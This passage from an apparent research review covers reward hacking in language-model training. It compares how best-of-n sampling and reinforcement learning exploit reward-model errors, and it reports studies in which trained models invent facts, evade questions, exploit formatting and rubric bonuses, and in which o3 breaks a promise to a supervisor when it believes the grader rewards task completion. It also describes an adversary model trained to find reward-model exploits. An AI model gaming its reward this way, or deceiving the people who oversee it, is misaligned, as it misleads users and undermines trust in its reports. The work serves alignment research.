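The constants α and β differ between the methods and depend on the size of the reward model. Under both formulas, the gold reward rises and then falls. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and it then predicted the results for 60,000.

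One prompt was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of 10 responses, "A sponge" scored highest, with a score of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. Of 100 responses, a description of a tornado scored highest, with a score of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. Of 30,000, the highest-scoring answer was a pothole. Its gold reward was 0.55, higher than that of the correct answer, "A sponge", so the gold reward model makes errors too.

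If errors were normally distributed and independent of the true reward, the gold reward would keep rising with the score. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall in gold reward to responses that no longer resemble the reward model's training data. Rare, very large errors could also make the gold reward fall from its peak, even if they were invariant. But if those errors were independent of the true reward, they could never push the gold reward below its starting value in best-of-n, because a better response would always have a better chance of being selected. The fitted curve eventually falls below its starting value, so if the formula holds that far, the errors must depend on the true reward.

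These curves don't show which method finds errors in fewer tries. In best-of-n, the KL divergence grows with the logarithm of n, while in reinforcement learning without a KL penalty it grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Doubling d therefore takes about twice as many training steps, but in best-of-n it takes an increase from 1,000 responses per prompt to about 50 billion. Changes to the language model that don't affect the score also add to the KL divergence. For such reasons, Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare methods. At equal scores, the two methods looked more alike, though reinforcement learning had the larger error at first and reached a higher peak in gold reward.

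*Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025) estimates that best-of-n would need 10⁶ to 10⁸ responses per prompt to match the gains from about 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning. Earlier work on mathematics had put the figure at 100 to 1,000. The 2025 estimate is extrapolated from fitted lines, and it concerns performance on the task, not errors in the reward.

### Two reward models of equal accuracy

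Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, ran both methods against the same reward models. They built one reward model from Qwen and one from Llama, each with 1 to 2 billion parameters, and gave the Qwen model less training data so that both were 79.8% accurate. Their gold reward was the average of two larger reward models, one from each family. Judges from a third family, Gemma, agreed with it on about 86% of pairs. They rescaled scores and gold rewards to have the same average and spread on the starting models' responses, and measured the error as the difference between the two. (They call it rent, by analogy with economics.)

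Best-of-n sampling drew 256 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, 256,000 in total. Reinforcement learning ran for 600 steps with a KL penalty, using 64 prompts per step and 8 responses per prompt, 307,200 responses in total. Each run was repeated with three seeds, and the resulting language models were tested on 500 prompts not used in training.

The table gives the share of the gain in score that the gold reward did not match. For example, if the score rises by 2 points and the gold reward by 1.2, the share is 40%. A negative share means that the gold reward rose more than the score.

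| Language model, reward model | Best-of-n, KL divergence of 4 | Reinforcement learning, KL divergence of 4 | Reinforcement learning, step 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Qwen | 24% | 14% | 41% |
| Qwen, Llama | 28% | −14% | 43% |
| Llama, Qwen | 37% | 45% | 61% |
| Llama, Llama | 34% | 17% | 66% |

Best-of-n reaches a KL divergence of 4 with about 148 responses per prompt. At that divergence, reinforcement learning had a smaller share of error than best-of-n in three of the four pairings. But the reinforcement learning runs ended at much higher divergences, between 112 and 261. In the first run with Qwen as both models, the share of error rose from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600. The gold reward peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat, so nearly all the later gain in score was error.

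Invariant errors could have produced the best-of-n results. Both reward models' scores correlate with the gold reward at about 0.71, the same as in the earlier best-of-100 example, where the true reward and the error were independent and varied equally. The winner's score in that example was 2.51 standard deviations above average and its true reward was 1.77 above, so by this measure 29% of the gain was error. The measured shares of 24% to 37% are close to that, though the comparison assumes that the correlation is similar among responses to a single prompt. Wang and colleagues also found that the share shrinks as reward models improve. In best-of-64, it fell from 42% for reward models trained on 5,000 pairs to 17% for those trained on 80,000.

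The shares at the end of reinforcement learning, 41% to 66%, are much harder to reconcile with invariance. The trained model wrote one response to each test prompt, and nobody selected among responses by score. If the errors were invariant within each prompt and independent of the true reward, the training prompts would not help predict errors on new ones. The test responses would then have had average errors, and the whole gain in score would have come from better answers. Because of the rescaling, the measured share would have been negative, at about −40%. Error in the gold reward may explain some of the measured shares, but it is unlikely to explain all of them, given how often the Gemma judges agreed with that reward.

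The two methods scored similar numbers of responses, but the comparison between them is uneven. Best-of-n scored 256 responses to each test prompt. Reinforcement learning scored about 31 responses to each of 10,000 other prompts, and none to the test prompts. The two also stopped at very different KL divergences. Because both methods maximized the score, the results show the average error of their final responses, not the number of tries they needed to find an exploit.

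### Formatting, fabrication and evasion

To find out what the errors consisted of, Wang and colleagues wrote rules that each remove one behavior from a response, such as formatting or a closing summary, without changing the other words. They then rescored the edited responses. Together, the removed behaviors accounted for 30% of the increase in error when both models were Qwen and 6% to 12% in the other pairings.

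When both models were Qwen, formatting accounted for 35% of the error, partly offset by other behaviors. At step 100, formatting had still been reducing the error, with a share of −20%. Best-of-n showed no error from formatting. The formatting error therefore appeared only after the language model had learned to write differently.

Length accounted for 14% to 30% of the increase in error. Wang and colleagues estimated this by comparing responses of different lengths from the three seeds to the same prompt at the same step. The share was largest for the pairing in which responses grew most, from 218 to 847 tokens. This estimate is correlational and overlaps with the formatting estimate. Together, the rules and length explain at most about half of the increase.

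Two sets of questions revealed more of it, one with 300 factual questions and the other about 300 things that don't exist, such as the "Mazzarstead Seed Sovereignty Act of 2014".

| Language model | Factual questions answered correctly | Factual questions left unanswered | Invents details about nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen trained against the Qwen reward model | 35% | 10% | 97% |
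| Qwen trained against the Llama reward model | 21% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama before training | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Llama trained against the Qwen reward model | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Llama trained against the Llama reward model | 2% | 98% | 30% |

The models trained against the Llama reward model typically explained how to look up the answer instead of giving it. Two reward models with the same accuracy thus led to nearly opposite failures, which matched differences in the reward models' scores. The Qwen reward model scored invented details 0.46 to 0.73 standard deviations above honest uncertainty on the starting models' responses. The Llama reward model scored invented details about half a standard deviation below honest uncertainty on responses from the Qwen model trained against it.

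Flattery did not become more common, although it came with large errors. Responses that accepted a user's wrong suggestion had errors 0.37 to 1.37 standard deviations higher than those that didn't. But the reward models scored the two kinds about equally, and the errors differed only because the gold reward was lower for flattery. Reinforcement learning selects for higher scores, so it doesn't favor an error that doesn't raise a response's score above the alternatives.

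### Which errors a policy gradient amplifies

Shang and colleagues explain mathematically why training amplifies some errors and leaves others harmless. In their simplified language model, every response has a number called a logit, and a higher logit makes the response more probable. At each moment of training, the logit of response y changes at the rate

π(y)A(y)‖φ(y)‖² + the sum over other responses z of π(z)A(z) φ(z)·φ(y)

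Here π is a response's probability, A is its score minus the current average score, and φ is its list of features. The first term is the response's effect on itself. The second is the effect of other responses on it, which is large when their features are similar to its own.

Suppose ‖φ‖² = 1 for every response. A response with a probability of 10% and a score one point above average contributes 0.1 to its own logit's rate of change. A response with a probability of one in a million and a score ten points above average contributes 0.00001, which is 10,000 times less. A large error therefore has almost no effect if the language model hardly ever writes the response. Shang and colleagues prove that this holds even when training uses the exact average over all responses instead of a sample, though their guarantee weakens exponentially with training time.

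Rare responses can still affect training if they share features and errors. Suppose that a million long responses each have a probability of 10⁻⁷ and a score one point above average, and that φ(z)·φ(y) = 0.5 for any two of them. Each contributes only 10⁻⁷ to its own logit's rate of change, but together they add 0.05 to the rate for every long response. If a random half of them scored one point below average instead, the contributions would almost cancel. Shuffling the errors would therefore remove most of what a model can learn from rare responses through reinforcement learning.

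How much an error matters also depends on the optimization method. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n, but that in reinforcement learning it can do worse than a less accurate one. Shang and colleagues developed a measure of accuracy that ignores some harmless errors and tested it on 13 reward models. It usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4. This may be partly because their theory covers a single prompt and a much simpler model than a neural network.

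### Exploits that the language model can write

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added known errors to a reward and observed how soon training exploited them. One language model judged each response against a written rubric, and a second judge added 0.5 points if the response had a chosen feature. The features were particular words, a blessing, self-praise and a specific format. The researchers tested each feature separately by training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on instruction-following tasks and on health questions, for eight settings in total.

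Exploitation began in six of the eight settings, between steps 68 and 478. It generally began earlier when the feature was about as common in good responses as in bad ones during the first 60 steps. Self-praise was more common in bad responses, and the model took more than 450 steps to begin exploiting it on both kinds of task. The model did not exploit blessings on instruction-following tasks or the format on health questions. The researchers suspect it wrote these too rarely to discover the bonus.

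The format was also hard to write. When asked for each feature directly, the untrained model produced the format 66% of the time and the other features at least 95% of the time. After the model found the format bonus during training, exploitation spread slowly, rising from 20% to 30% of high-scoring responses over about 140 steps. Changing the bonus to 0.3 or 1 point had almost no effect on this pace. A larger error therefore doesn't necessarily speed up a search that has trouble producing the right inputs.

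### A language model trained to write exploits

Bukharin and colleagues trained a language model, the adversary, specifically to find exploits, which ordinary reinforcement learning finds only as a by-product of looking for high scores. They compared it with two other methods. One replaces words in a response with synonyms and keeps the versions whose scores rise most. The other is ordinary reinforcement learning, run for three times the number of steps that gave the best results. An attack succeeded if the reward model scored the attacking response higher than another response but the judge preferred the other one. The table gives success rates. For the first three columns, people judged 50 samples per method.

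| Reward model | Synonyms | Prolonged reinforcement learning | Adversary | Adversary, judged by Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Gemma 27B | 20% | 20% | 100% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 13% | 24% | 83% | 24% |
| Nemotron 340B | 18% | 18% | 79% | 82% |

The choice of judge can matter a lot, as it does for the 70-billion-parameter model. Bukharin and colleagues note that the exploits may also fool language-model judges, which would make the adversary look less successful than it was.

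Simulations with a gold reward model also used the stricter definition, which requires an above-average score and a gold reward more than 1.96 standard deviations below average. The adversary succeeded on all 128 test prompts, while prolonged reinforcement learning succeeded on 1.3% and synonyms on none. Responses from prolonged reinforcement learning were often good answers with minor oddities, such as too much formatting.

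These figures don't measure speed either. The adversary had 4 attempts per prompt and the synonym method had 50 or 100, but the adversary had already trained on many scored responses for 12 hours on 16 processors. It also used a second reward model as a rough indication of the true reward. When it relied less on the second model, its success rate in the simulations fell from 93% to 16%.

Still, if the errors were invariant, knowing the true reward would not be enough to match the adversary's success rate. Suppose the errors are independent of the true reward and normally distributed with constant variance. A searcher who can write answers with a true reward just low enough to meet the strict definition would then succeed with 2.5% of them, or on about 10% of prompts with four attempts each. The adversary succeeded much more often, which suggests that it had learned which bad answers the reward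 model overrates.

The adversary mostly learned attacks specific to one reward model. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that merely repeated the prompt, and the largest Nemotron model gave high scores to responses without punctuation. Attacks on one reward model transferred weakly or not at all to the others. Within a single model, however, the errors had enough in common for retraining to work. After two rounds, each with about 1,000 of the adversary's responses added to the data, the same kind of attack no longer succeeded.

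### Beliefs about the grader

A policy gradient can reinforce a feature only after the language model has written it. A model that already believes its grader favors the feature could write it on the first try. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested how much such beliefs affect behavior. They trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One set described a company where an automated grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while the leaders want honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could finish a coding task only by breaking the promise.

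They applied this to OpenAI's o3 at two points in a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The model therefore became more sensitive to beliefs about the grader during the run. Sensitivity was also high in a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to exploit its rewards. Reversing the documents' claims about which coding style the grader preferred changed this version's use of the style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

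A correct belief about a reward model's errors would work like knowing which block of inputs contains the exploits, and a wrong one would waste tries. But Højmark and colleagues gave the models these beliefs, so the experiment doesn't measure how often models form correct ones on their own.

### The missing test with equal numbers of tries

None of these experiments measures how much a pattern in the errors speeds up the search for exploits. Under the theory, the speedup could be anywhere from a few percent to a hundredfold or more. Measuring it would require running the same search twice with the same number of tries, once with a reward model's real errors and once with those errors shuffled across inputs.

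Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, came closest. They trained two small language models on decimal arithmetic with a checker that made either random errors or errors tied to a feature of the response. Both cases used 256 scored responses per step. With random errors at rates of 20% and 50%, the models learned more slowly but ended with similar accuracy. When the checker accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one, it was accepting nearly every response by about step 50, and accuracy stalled. Gupta and Joshi also report that a keyword went unexploited when it made the checker accept wrong answers only half the time.

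This is good evidence that the arrangement of errors matters in training. But the patterned errors were not a reshuffling of the random ones, and the error rates differed. The researchers also built the errors into an arithmetic checker, whereas a reward model's errors come from its own training. The experiment compares the trained models' accuracy, not the number of tries before the first exploit.

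A direct test could measure a reward model's errors against a gold reward, shuffle them among the responses to each prompt, and add them back to the gold rewards. Best-of-n, reinforcement learning and a trained adversary would then search both the original and shuffled versions on equal budgets. Shuffling can change the number of exploits because it separates errors from the true rewards they occurred with. A second control should shuffle errors only among responses with similar true rewards, which keeps the number of exploits nearly the same.

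Permuting the errors is harder in reinforcement learning because the model being trained writes responses that aren't on any list prepared in advance. A program could give each new response an error drawn at random from the measured ones, using the response's text as the random seed so that the same response always gets the same error. The measured errors should include errors on responses that models wrote after training, since Lamparth and colleagues proved that a fixed test set can't show what training will do.
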